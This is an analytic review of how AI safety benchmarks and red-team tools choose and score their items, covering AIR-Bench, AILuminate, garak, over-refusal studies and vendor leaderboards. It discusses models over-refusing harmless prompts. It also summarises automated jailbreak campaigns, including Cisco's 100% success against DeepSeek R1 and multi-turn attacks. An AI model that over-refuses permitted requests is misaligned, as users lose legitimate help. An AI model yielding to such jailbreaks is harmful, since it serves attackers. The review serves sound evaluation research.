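Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from older tests. The program therefore searches for topics on which the ranking changes.

AutoBencher found topics on which models ranked differently than they did on existing tests. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from 8th to 2nd. Across the history tests, the correlation with the predicted ranking was 0.95 for human-made datasets and 0.61 for AutoBencher's.

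Some of these changes may be noise. With 50 questions on a topic, a score of 60% has a standard error of about seven points, and a search for surprising rankings will favour topics where chance produced them. AutoBencher reduces this problem by generating a new, larger set of questions on the topic it selects. If the shifts persist there, they show real gaps in knowledge. But a model's score on Fordism doesn't show how well it does on economics as a whole, so it is a poor basis for choosing a model for an economics course.

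For safety, the same team had the program search for harmful topics with the highest attack success rate averaged across models, without rewarding separation between models. The resulting prompts succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, an older set. Maximising average failure favours weaknesses that models share, and if every model failed every prompt, the suite would not separate them at all. A suite chosen this way keeps the shared failures that selection for spread discards, but it still overstates how often models fail in ordinary use.

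### Changing the prompts in safety benchmarks

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* ranked 13 open models on safety under every combination of five prompt sets and four scoring methods. It left out a fifth method because that method marked nearly every response as unsafe.

Models at the top and bottom of the rankings moved little. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. A buyer could therefore rely on any of these combinations to avoid the worst models, but not to choose between two average ones.

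The nine-place range reflects changes in both prompts and scoring. When only the prompts changed, a typical model's estimated rate of unsafe responses had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 15.5 when only the scoring method changed. The study calls this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

Models in the middle of a ranking can also change places when the items stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. Across 12 versions, the rankings of six models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two versions. The reversals again mainly involved models in the middle.

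The way prompts are chosen can make results depend more on the judge. HarmEval, one of the five prompt sets, contains prompts that an automatic classifier selected for highly toxic wording. Its estimated unsafe rates had a standard deviation of 19.7 points across scoring methods, compared with 10.7 for StrongREJECT, whose prompts were chosen for having specific, checkable answers. The prompt sets also differ in other ways, but toxic wording plausibly produces more responses on which judges disagree.

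The five benchmarks ranked models similarly on requests about fraud and adult content, but not on requests about privacy, political campaigning or hate. Giving more weight to privacy could therefore change a safety ranking, and which models rose or fell would depend on which benchmark's privacy prompts the evaluator used. This is an inference from the category results, as the experiment did not reweight the categories.

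### Whether spread mostly reflects capability

If more capable models score better on nearly every safety benchmark, selecting items that spread models' scores apart could produce a test that measures capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely capability and safety scores are related. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single score for each model, using the weighted sum that varied most across models. This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, counting a higher benchmark score as safer.

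| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

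The worry is justified for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, which correlate with capability more strongly than two capability tests correlate with each other on average (0.68). The correlations for bias are much weaker, and with 26 models, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with no correlation. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, and capability accounts for much of the spread in scores. Ren and colleagues regard that test as hard to misuse because a developer can't improve the score just by building a more capable model.

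The choice of items within one benchmark can even change the sign of the correlation between its scores and capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that contain enough information to answer and some ambiguous ones that don't. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for scores on the answerable questions and −0.37 for scores on the ambiguous ones. An evaluator who kept only the answerable questions would therefore tend to rank capable models as less biased, while keeping only the ambiguous ones would tend to favour weaker models.

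Ren and colleagues compared whole benchmarks and did not select items to spread out models' scores, so their results are only indirect evidence of what such selection would do. Their models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and such a wide range makes capability a strong predictor. Among today's leading models, which are closer in capability, other differences may account for more of the spread in scores.

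Models seem to differ mainly in strictness on refusal tests, as they did in the item response studies. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. Larger models were not reliably better at refusing harmful prompts while answering harmless ones. From the oldest to the newest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo they tested, refusals fell from 57% to 13% on the hard set of harmless prompts and from 95% to 62% on harmful prompts. A suite of only harmful prompts would rank the older version as much safer, and selecting the prompts that best separate the two versions would make the gap look even larger.

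## How much of real-world harm the test suites cover

An evaluator can look for gaps in a suite without running it on any model, by comparing its items with a list of risks, with records of harm or with what people ask chatbots in practice. The evaluator can check which kinds of harm the suite includes and in what proportions, whether it distinguishes severe failures from mild ones, and whether it tests the model on single messages, long conversations or tasks that the model carries out with software tools.

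A test suite can include a type of harm but misrepresent how often it occurs, how severe it is, or how it develops. For example, a suite may give self-harm a twelfth of its items when the topic comes up in about one request in 2,000. It may also score a careless remark the same as a detailed plan, and test only single messages although the danger can build up over weeks of conversation.

### How two broad suites choose their items

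*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its risks from eight regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. It sorts them into 45 categories and then into 314 specific risks, such as hate speech about people's occupations. Language models wrote 5 to 10 basic prompts for each risk, and people edited them. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, which brought the total to 5,694, or about 18 per risk.

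A list made this way covers the risks that lawmakers and company lawyers have foreseen. How much each topic counts also depends on how finely the documents divide it. A topic divided into twenty specific risks gets about ten times as many prompts as a topic divided into two, regardless of how much harm each causes.

An MLCommons working group agreed on AILuminate's 12 hazard categories. The official set has 1,000 prompts per category and is confidential. Developers can use a practice set of the same size, and MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. The overall grade combines all the responses, so each category makes up a twelfth of it.

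Four of the five MLCommons grades are relative, or norm-referenced in Glaser's terms. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, at a violation rate of 0.1% of responses. For the others, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores as a reference. A model is Good if its violation rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, Fair if it is up to three times the reference rate, and Poor beyond that. A model that violates the policy in 2.5% of responses is therefore Good when the reference rate is 2%. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 1%, the same model becomes Fair, even though its responses haven't changed.

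A category can also test less than its name suggests. AILuminate has a category for specialised advice, including medical advice, but its judges check only whether the response carries a disclaimer. They would pass a wrong dose with a disclaimer and fail a correct dose without one. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. AIR-Bench gives full marks only for refusing, so an accurate answer and a dangerous one can both score zero.

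### Equal numbers, unequal harm

When every category has the same number of prompts, even an uncommon harm gets enough for a usable estimate. With 1,000 prompts, a measured failure rate of 2% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. But a plain average over such a suite can differ greatly from an average over real requests.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* illustrates this by multiplying the share of AIR-Bench prompts that a model did not refuse by the share of real queries of the same kind in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the results for two of the paper's 20 models.

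| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus refuses | Llama 3 8B refuses | Opus: unrefused per 100,000 queries | Llama: unrefused per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
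| Plain average, or total | | 85.1% | 82.9% | 2,000 | 1,368 |

If the four categories count equally, Opus refuses slightly more than Llama. When the categories are weighted by real use, Opus lets through 46% more risky queries than Llama, because it refuses less often in by far the most common category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes the weighting as preserving the ranking of models, which is true within each category but not when the categories are combined.

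Weighting failures by severity could reverse the order again. AILuminate treats sexual content as a hazard only in some contexts, since an operator may want a model that writes it. If complying with a sexual request does less than about a fifteenth as much harm as a failure in the other categories, Opus is again the safer model. Few benchmarks help with that judgment. Of the 210 safety benchmarks in the same review, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 give a principled reason for their levels. AIR-Bench gives half marks for ambiguous responses, but this measures how far the model complied rather than how much harm the response could do.

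The table is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that models refuse real queries as often as they refuse AIR-Bench prompts of the same kind, but those prompts are meant to make the risky intention clear. WildChat's users are also not typical of all users.

The review also includes a small trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health that combines failure rates with estimates of use and severity. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because ChatGPT had an estimated 59% of use and Claude 3%. This difference matters to a health agency deciding where to act first, and failure rates alone don't show it, though it doesn't mean that either model is more dangerous in a given conversation.

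### Audits against lists of risks

Before writing AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against their 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older collections, covered 32. None had prompts about automated decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, although the EU, the US and China all address these in regulation. AIR-Bench covers all 45 because its makers wrote it from that list, so a different list might expose gaps in it too.

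*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks and lists model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them. The team used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the items on that list, then grouped the labels under the four risks. A question can count more than once.

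| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such weapons) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

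The large number of questions under manipulation is misleading. Most are labelled as tests of hallucination, and more than four-fifths of those come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination. All but 31 of the 844 questions under loss of control are labelled as tests of misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

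The very small counts are also uncertain. The researchers compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so this check can't measure how well the model recognises weapons questions.

A bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues picked five that large developers often report, plus Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the six test knowledge or reasoning, and none is a dedicated red-teaming suite. The audit is good evidence that common benchmarks don't cover loss of control, but it doesn't show that there are no public tests for it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the code's four risks.

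McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined the documentation of 26 benchmarks rather than their questions. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision about a model, and estimated how serious each would be. BenchRisk, their scoring scheme, awards points for precautions that make a failure less likely or less serious. On comprehensiveness, AILuminate scored 51 out of 100, AIR-Bench scored 43, and HellaSwag, the test of common sense, scored 59.

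HellaSwag can rank higher because the score doesn't measure breadth. A benchmark scores well if its stated scope is no wider than what it covers, so a narrow test can outscore a broader one that overstates its scope. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task too broadly to cover it. Defining the task too broadly seems a fair complaint about a suite whose makers call its result "safety". The eight-point gap between AILuminate and AIR-Bench deserves less weight because some of the researchers helped to build AILuminate, the list of failures grew out of that work, and five reviewers who separately scored one benchmark agreed only moderately.

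### Audits against records of harm

Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 170 test risks that their makers specified in advance, following lists of what people expect to go wrong. Incident databases collect reports of failures that have already happened. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes the concern that lists derived from regulation or theory may miss failures that emerge in deployed systems, and proposes a child-safety evaluation based on incidents and expert guidance.

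The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). That study compares the incidents with the risks that developers report for their models. The comparison is useful evidence of which risks developers have in mind, but the risks they report may differ from the ones they test for.

Recorded incidents are most useful for showing which kinds of harm the suites miss, since one well-documented case is enough to reveal a gap. They are much worse at showing proportions because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes, the main databases rely mostly on news and trade media. A chatbot that encourages a suicide may make headlines, while slightly wrong tax advice to 100,000 people probably won't. An evaluator who chose items in proportion to incidents would partly be choosing them for their effect on an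 audience, as with the blackmail scenario. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges reporting bias but considers incidents reasonable material for testing a map of risks, and they seem good enough for that.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats incident counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many cases go unreported. Recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The rise could be due to more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. Calculating the rate of incidents in deployment also requires knowing how many interactions the counts came from.

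### Conversations and agents

About 68% of the 210 benchmarks test isolated single exchanges. Building a benchmark from real conversations does not necessarily fix this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, which started from over a million real chat logs and included conversation histories of five turns, but scored only a single response.

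*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audits three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers distilled safety rules from the benchmarks' existing cases, generated 500 new cases, and looked for unsafe behaviour that the rules did not prevent. They found such behaviour in all three models they tested, though in some environments the existing cases already gave fairly broad protection. This check is more demanding than matching category names, because two cases with the same label can go wrong in different ways. But the models were small and cheap and the cases were artificial, so the results don't show how often users would run into the gaps.

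### Whether filling a gap would improve prediction

None of these audits compares scores with behaviour after release, so none can show that a more complete suite would predict that behaviour better. Missing risk categories may hardly matter for ranking models, as the six-item tests that Spagliardi and colleagues drew from AIR-Bench suggest. If models that fail more often on the included risks also fail more often on the missing ones, adding the missing categories will make testing more expensive but barely change the ranking.

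Gaps in coverage matter more for estimating how often a model fails than for separating models. The Claude 3 models did best on AIR-Bench overall, with average refusal rates as high as 89%, but they refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law. That weakness has little effect on an average that weights 45 categories equally. If a large share of real risky requests were of this kind, it could account for most of the model's failures. An evaluator could test whether adding items to fill such gaps helps by forecasting the failure rate in deployment with and without them, then checking which forecast was closer to the observed rate.

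### Harms that change and harms that are rare

One could reasonably reply to the audits that no fixed suite could mirror use that changes every month. The list of risks changes too. When OpenAI revised its usage policies in January 2024, it removed the entry that AIR-Bench classifies as military and warfare. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the prompts in that category, and AIR-Bench still counted the responses that weren't refusals against them. Zeng and colleagues plan regular updates, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. Privacy makes it almost impossible to use recorded prompts from real users, according to Ghosh and colleagues. OpenAI can replay its own traffic, but outside evaluators usually can't access it.

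Changes in use are a good reason not to expect an exact match between a test suite and real-world requests, but a weaker reason to ignore proportions. An evaluator can keep the same prompts and reweight the categories as use changes. This takes much less work than writing a new suite, though new kinds of request still need new prompts.

Rare harms are a stronger reason not to match test prompts to real use. If MLCommons had drawn its 12,000 prompts in the proportions found in WildChat, it would have about 712 on sexual content, 95 on violence, 17 on hate and 6 on self-harm. Six prompts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. MLCommons's equal allocation overstates how common self-harm is, but it measures how a model responds to self-harm much better.

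For the rarest harms, even a very large suite may not be enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a perfect result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model causes some harm either at a rate p or at half that rate. If it passes n independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

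Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. If p is 1%, this result multiplies the odds that the model's harmful-response rate is p rather than half of p by 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The factor is 0.77 if p is one in 1,000, and 0.997 if p is one in 100,000, which is practically no evidence. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean responses can't halve the odds.

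Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that for such harms evaluators should look for tests that better separate dangerous models from safe ones, rather than add more prompts. If a dangerous model would fail an attack campaign nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten, a single pass is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of one in 1,000. These failure rates are invented, and those of a real campaign would be hard to establish when few models are known to be dangerous. But the arithmetic supports testing for catastrophic harms with items that look nothing like ordinary use, as long as nobody reads the result as the share of users who will be harmed.

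## How red-team tools and vendors choose and score their tests

Many companies that use AI models run a free tool or hire a security vendor instead of writing their own safety tests, and managers often see the result as a single score. The choice of tool limits what a test can find. CSET compares this to choosing equipment for a red team that is testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but carrying them may give the team away when it tries to trick the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, a test that finds no problems gives a false sense of security.

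### How garak ranks its attacks

NVIDIA offers garak, a free program that automatically attacks language models. Its attacks come in sets called probes, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and programs called detectors judge the responses. The developers sort the probes into tiers for users who don't have time to run them all.

| Tier | Name | What should worry the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of concern | A low pass rate, or a low score relative to other models |
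| 2 | Compete with state of the art | A low score relative to other models |
| 3 | Informational | Depends on how the user plans to use the model |
| 9 | Unlisted | Usually nothing, since these probes are duplicates, outdated or not adversarial |

Garak's developers put a probe in a higher tier if it reveals a security risk, if it tests resistance to adversarial prompts, or if the set-up that makes the weakness dangerous is common. For example, they consider it useful to know whether a model can help attack a popular templating language, but not whether it can help attack one that has only ever run on long-obsolete VAX computers. The tiers therefore take some account of how many systems an attack could harm, but not of how often anyone attempts it.

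The developers also consider how models compare with one another. They find a probe's result not particularly useful if nearly all models perform middlingly on it, and they use such considerations to break ties between tiers. The name of Tier 2 reflects the same idea. One Tier 2 probe tests whether a model will write malicious code. If every leading model did so 70% of the time, the user of an average model would have no reason to worry under the tier's guidance.

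Harmful content is mostly outside garak's scope. The developers define security as protecting a system and its data, which they say excludes making a model say rude things. A good garak score is therefore weak evidence about how a model responds to a suicidal teenager.

### Good relative scores and poor absolute ones

According to garak's *Calibration*, the program compares each model with a reference group that the developers call a "bag". They look for recent models of various sizes, prefer those with openly available weights, and include no more than two from any provider. The comparison produces a Z-score:

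Z = (model's pass rate − reference group's average pass rate) / standard deviation of the group's pass rates

For each probe, garak gives two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first is for the pass rate, which is one minus the attack success rate. A pass rate below 40% gets a 1 or a 2. The second is for the Z-score, which measures the result relative to other models. A Z-score of 0 is average, and a positive one is better than average. On this relative scale, garak's *Reporting* describes the top 15% of models as great and the bottom 15% as terrible.

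The two grades can disagree completely, as in this invented example of one model's results on two probes.

| Probe | Group's average pass rate | Standard deviation | Model's pass rate | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 8 points | 32% | +1.5 |
| Y | 97% | 2 points | 93% | −2.0 |

The model gets its best relative grade on probe X, where 68% of the attacks succeed, and its worst on probe Y, where only 7% succeed.

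When garak combines results into a single score, it takes the worse of the two grades for each probe. This keeps failures that models share, which selection for spread discards. If every model fails probe X, the low pass rate still lowers every model's score. But the model also gets a very low grade on probe Y, so the combined grades no longer show that attacks succeed about ten times as often on X.

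The program next takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the top two tiers, which gives extra weight to low grades. Four Tier 1 probes graded 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. Tier 1 then counts twice as much as Tier 2, and the lower tiers don't count. If the harmonic mean for Tier 2 is 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3, or 3.0.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* presents this number as a rough estimate of a system's risk. The formula doesn't account for how often people attempt each attack. The developers chose the 2:1 weighting and the grade boundaries using their judgment, informed by experience with the tool. The score can direct attention to serious weaknesses, but two systems that both score 3.0 could have very different rates of harm in use.

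The developers write that relying on the score instead of the full run report is a security risk "without exceptions", and garak's *analyze* describes the score as "lossy and difficult to make comparable". They also warn that garak scores are, by design, not stable over time. A model that passes 62% of a probe's attacks has a Z-score of +1.2 if the reference group averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a newer group averages 75% with the same spread, the Z-score falls to −1.3, and the relative grade drops from best to worst without any change in the model's responses. The developers say new versions of garak will most likely lower a model's score, so a company comparing scores across versions could mistake a software update for a decline in safety.

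By default, garak also reports how many prompts succeeded in at least one attempt. Users can therefore see results for single and repeated attempts side by side. Having both would have prevented some of the mismatched comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues found.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match leading American models at a much lower training cost. Within days, researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, tested it with colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly chose 50 of HarmBench's 400 prompts and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They checked for successful jailbreaks with automatic methods and human oversight. The assessment cost less than $50.

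The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts on R1. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and rates between 36% and 96% for the four other models. (Cisco named the OpenAI model as o1-preview when describing its method and as o1 in its results.)

Because the 50 prompts were drawn at random, the results can be used to estimate how often the attacks would succeed on the full benchmark. The 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 100% for R1 and about 15% to 40% for o1, so chance can't explain the gap between them. But the attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the next most vulnerable model, two prompts fewer than against R1, with an interval of about 86% to 99.5%. The test gives strong evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1, but almost none that it was easier to jailbreak than every other model.

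Cisco did not choose prompts that R1 was likely to fail, but it did choose the model partly for its publicity. Its researchers explained that R1 had dominated the headlines for a week with little discussion of its security. That is a sensible reason to run a test and doesn't bias the 100% figure, but it affects which models the public hears about.

The result is weak evidence of how often R1 did harm in use. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request and that one in 100 of the people making these requests runs a jailbreaking program. Then 10 out of a million conversations would involve such an attack, and at the measured rates R1 would fail in all 10 and o1 in two or three. The other 990 harmful requests would be undisguised, and the total would depend much more on how the models handle those, which Cisco's headline figure doesn't cover. Cisco's researchers also suggested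 that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but the test can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put less effort into safety training.

### Whether vendors profit from alarming results

The same post stressed the importance of third-party guardrails, which are filters that block harmful prompts and responses while a model runs. Cisco sells guardrails together with automated model testing, and its researchers said their R1 test used a method similar to that product's.

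Vendors arguably have reason to choose items that make models fail, so their published failure rates would tend to overstate the danger. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a security test, so they rely on demonstrations. A scan that finds nothing is hard to sell, and vendors that sell a remedy gain when a test finds a problem. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in strength.

There is some support for the claim about buyers. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, issued *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) to help buyers tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or can only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.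 The article describes several of OWASP's warning signs:

- stock jailbreak libraries that a vendor passes off as original work;
- vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage;
- tests that look only at a model's output when the product also uses tools or takes actions;
- scores that don't explain how the vendor calculates severity or how someone else could reproduce the results.

OWASP's warning suggests that these practices occur, but its list doesn't show how common they are. Two of them could also make a product look safer than it is, because a vendor that promises complete coverage and never tests the product's tools may miss the most serious problems.

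The claim that vendors sell remedies has the strongest support, at least for Cisco. A notice in its report *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which tested eight open-weight models, states that the findings are meant to "highlight potential risks and the value of professional AI security solutions". Cisco tested 15 proprietary models in 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the findings were designed to inform the company's own security product and its public leaderboard. The study argued that if no model withstands repeated attacks, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", where Cisco's guardrails operate. That argument may still be right, since a company can sell a remedy its customers need.

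The weakest step is the claim that a clean scan is hard to sell. OWASP's guide indirectly supports it by treating custom tests that produce novel findings as a sign of a good vendor. A vendor that tests a sound system thoroughly and finds nothing new would have trouble meeting that standard. But some customers want a clean result. SiliconANGLE notes that the EU's AI Act and a US government risk framework both require adversarial robustness tests but don't specify which attacks to include. A company that only needs to show it ran a test has reason to hire a lenient vendor, which would bias results in the opposite direction.

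Not all of Cisco's published results suggest exaggeration. In the 2026 study, Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran attacks over several turns of conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was more than 55 percentage points higher in the conversations. But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, and only about 8% of the conversational attacks succeeded against one of them. The article's headline doesn't mention the Nova results.

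None of this evidence measures bias in vendors' choice of items, so that bias is only an inference from their incentives. Someone could measure it by giving the same system to vendors that sell guardrails and to testers that don't, then comparing the failure rates. Customers could also compare a vendor's prompts with those in their own logs.

### Two vendor leaderboards

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes how the company, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built its test. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting any particular model. A colleague who hadn't seen any model's responses then chose the prompts for the test. This prevents the bias that Phang and colleagues found against the model used as a filter. Some bias may remain because the red-teamers had trained mostly on three models, two of which are on the leaderboard.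 Scale AI acknowledges that this could help or hurt those models.

The leaderboard counts only responses that are likely to be harmful by any standard, and three specialists have to agree on each one. A vendor that wanted only to alarm its customers would probably use a looser rule. Under the leaderboard's rule, the eight models gave between 8 and 67 harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts (0.8% to 6.7%). The margins of error for the top six models overlap, so the ranking mainly separates these six from the bottom two.

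Failure rates are far higher on another vendor's leaderboard. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used a tool from the company Aymara to generate 25 adversarial prompts for each of ten safety policies. The 20 models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, or failure rates of about 14% to 48%. For one policy, the prompt generator was instructed to "surface edge cases and pressure points". Contreras concludes that the results highlight the need for tools like Aymara's.

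The two sets of failure rates can't be compared directly. A response that gives legal advice without a disclaimer violates one of Aymara's policies, but Scale AI's definition of serious harm doesn't include such a response. Aymara also uses an AI judge to score responses, while Scale AI uses people. A headline figure therefore depends heavily on the vendor's choices, even if the vendor doesn't intend to exaggerate.

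The choice of categories also affects scores on Aymara's test. On average, models responded safely to 95.7% of the misinformation prompts but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. Each policy makes up a tenth of the test, so privacy and impersonation add about 7.6 percentage points to the average model's failure rate, compared with 0.4 for misinformation. Some of the misinformation prompts are mild, such as a request to explain the theory that the Earth is flat, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of the prompts as much as any special weakness on privacy.

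### The case for hard tests

Vendors reasonably answer the complaint that their tests are unlike ordinary use by pointing out that attackers are persistent. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told Help Net Security that "real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal". Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench and AILuminate understate this risk because they test single exchanges. The developers of garak make a similar point, that an attacker needs a model to fail only once.

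Attackers look for whatever works, which is a strong argument for including hard items. How often an attack was used last month is a poor guide to how often it will be used after someone publishes a reliable version. A test that sampled only ordinary traffic would miss a weakness until people had begun to exploit it. A bank that deploys an AI agent with access to customers' accounts should want a vendor to try every attack it can.

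But a vendor's hardest attacks may miss the main source of harm. A hospital's chatbot may do more harm by giving wrong answers to sincere patients, and even the hardest jailbreaks would not reveal those errors.

### The antivirus dispute

Antivirus companies argued about the same problem more than a decade ago. In January 2013, the German laboratory AV-TEST announced that Microsoft's antivirus products had failed its certification for the second time running. As Owano (2013), in *Microsoft Security Essentials misses AV-Test Certified status*, reported, Microsoft put its detection rate at 72% of 100 samples of brand-new malware. (The Register's *AV-Test boss dismisses Microsoft criticism of malware test results* (2013) gives 78%.)

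Microsoft replied that the missed samples had affected only 0.0033% of its customers and that 94% of the samples had affected none. Andreas Marx, the head of AV-TEST, said this was to be expected. Several million new samples appeared every month, so his laboratory chose recent examples from each malware family (a group of related programs). He said a family had considerable impact even though any one sample had little.

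Both sides had a point, and the same issue arises with AI. The exact wording of a jailbreak prompt may never appear in real use, so counting how often people send that prompt would make almost any test look irrelevant. To weight results by frequency, an evaluator has to count *kinds* of request, as Marx counted families.

A year later, Microsoft commissioned an analysis that did this. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives had tested antivirus products on 129,253 malware files in September 2013. For AV-Comparatives' *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* (2014), Microsoft used reports from its customers' computers to work out how common each file and family was. The formula was

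customer impact = sum of (w × m) / sum of (w × M)

with both sums taken over all the families. For each family, w is the share of malware-affected computers that encountered it, m is the number of computers that encountered the files a product missed, and M is the number that encountered any of the family's files in the test. The table shows the results for five products.

| Product | Files missed | Customer impact, per 1,000 |
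|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| F-Secure | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 9.9% | 3.6 |
| Emsisoft | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| AhnLab | 9.5% | about 30 |

Microsoft missed about 20 times as many files as Emsisoft but had the same estimated impact on customers. Sophos missed six times as many as F-Secure but had about a seventh of the impact. AhnLab and Microsoft missed nearly the same share of files, but AhnLab's impact was more than eight times as large because the files it missed were more common. These differences appeared even though, according to AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2013* (2013), the original test already included more files from common families.

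The weighting formula counts frequency twice, which undermines AV-Comparatives' interpretation that Microsoft's score meant 356 in 100,000 systems would have been affected. If one family reaches ten times as many computers as another, both w and M are about ten times as large, so missing that family counts about 100 times as much. Microsoft also commissioned the analysis and supplied the data. It had no figures for some of the files that its own products missed and assumed that these were as uncommon as the test's low-prevalence files, which may have improved its score. AV-Comparatives called the report a prototype and was still publishing such analyses with Microsoft two years later (AV-Comparatives, 2016).

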